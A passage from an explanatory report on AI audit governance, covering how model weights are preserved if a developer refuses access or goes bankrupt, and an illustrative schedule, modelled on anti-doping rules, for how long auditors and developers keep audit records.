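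### If the developer refuses, fails or goes bankrupt

Fines and promises may have no effect on a bankrupt developer, which makes it harder to deal with than one that refuses to cooperate. Creditors could sell the weights or let the storage account lapse. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic also arrange for others to take over preserving the weights if it ceases to exist.

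| Arrangement | The developer refuses access | The developer loses or deletes the model | The developer goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise to preserve | No remedy except bad publicity | No remedy | Ends with the company, unless someone has agreed to take over |
| Legal duty to preserve and give access | A court can order access | A court can impose a penalty but can't restore the model | Works only if the law binds whoever takes over the files |
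| Escrow with a split key | The other two holders can open the file | The custodian still has an encrypted copy | Works if someone has paid the custodian in advance and the release terms survive bankruptcy |
| Second auditor | Can only read the record | Can only read the record | Can only read the record, unless the model is in escrow |
| Sealed training records | The refusal counts as a failed check | The missing files count as a failed check | Nobody can repeat the steps if the checkpoints are gone |
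| Copy kept by the auditor | The auditor can run it | The auditor can run it | The auditor can run it |

The auditor's copy works in all three cases, which is the best argument for keeping one. Escrow works almost as well and doesn't leave the auditor with a usable copy. A legal duty would probably be enough for most audits, because large developers have more to lose by defying a court than by allowing a re-run. If all of these failed, people could still read the auditor's record.

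### An illustrative retention schedule

Anti-doping rules show how to set different retention periods for different material. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 International Standard for Data Protection* sets a maximum period for each type of record and usually gives a reason. When an athlete has permission to take a banned medicine, for example, anti-doping organizations keep the certificate for ten years after it expires but the supporting medical documents for only 12 months. The agency acknowledges that no one can review the decision once the medical documents are destroyed, but accepts this because the documents are so sensitive.

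The schedule below applies the same approach to an AI audit. It is an illustration, not an existing standard, and a public authority would have to adapt it to the laws that govern its records. The seven-year period comes from US financial auditing.

| Material | Who keeps it | Normal period | What can extend it | Proof of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login to the model | Auditor | Until the last day of testing | A new written agreement | Developer's log of the canceled login |
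| Copy of the weights, if the test was impossible without one | Auditor | 7 days after the last test, and never more than 90 days in total | A court order naming the file, which then goes into escrow | Signed list of every copy, and a witnessed destruction of the key |
| Full training data or source code | Developer | The auditor takes no copy | Nothing | Developer's log of the files that left its systems |
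| Recorded activations | Auditor | 30 days after the final report | A dispute over a finding that depends on them | Deletion log that includes backups |
| Working methods for bypassing safeguards | Auditor, in separate encrypted storage | 1 year after the developer fixes the flaw | The same flaw in a newer model | Destruction of the key for that storage |
| Transcripts, outputs, scores, and short extracts of code or data that support a finding | Auditor | 7 years after the final report or the model's retirement, whichever is later | A lawsuit, an investigation or a serious incident | Signed certificate and destruction of the key |
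| The tested model, with its code, filters and settings | Developer | The same period as the transcripts | The same events | 60 days' notice to the auditor, then a signed certificate |
| Hashes, test plan, scoring rules, log of departures and final report | Auditor | Permanently | Not needed | Not needed |

The retention periods for the transcripts and the tested model end at the same time, because each is more useful with the other. The auditor keeps transcripts from every test it planned, so that it can't discard embarrassing ones as irrelevant. Personal details that don't affect a finding should be removed before the seven-year retention period begins.

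If an auditor deletes a method for bypassing safeguards, the evidence for the finding that relied on it becomes weaker. The auditor can reduce this loss by having the developer confirm the flaw in writing first. If the developer won't, the auditor should treat the finding as disputed and keep the method.

An extension shouldn't become permanent by default. The World Anti-Doping Agency allows one when a violation, investigation or lawsuit is pending or "reasonably anticipated", but the organization must first assess the risk of keeping the data. In an AI audit, someone should have to name the case, list the files needed and review the extension every six months.

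Suppose an auditor publishes its report on June 30, 2027, and the developer retires the model a year later. The auditor deletes the activations by July 30, 2027. The transcripts and the preserved model are due for deletion on June 30, 2035. In March 2035, the victims of a cyberattack sue the developer, and both the auditor and the developer suspend deletion of the files the case concerns. The case ends on November 10, 2036. The anti-doping standard allows until the end of the calendar quarter to clear computer systems, so under a similar rule they would delete the files by December 31, 2036.

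No certificate can prove that an auditor has deleted every copy, since an employee could have secretly saved one. The auditor can make a false or careless certificate less likely by recording where each copy is stored when the copy is made, and by letting an outside inspector check those locations, including backups.
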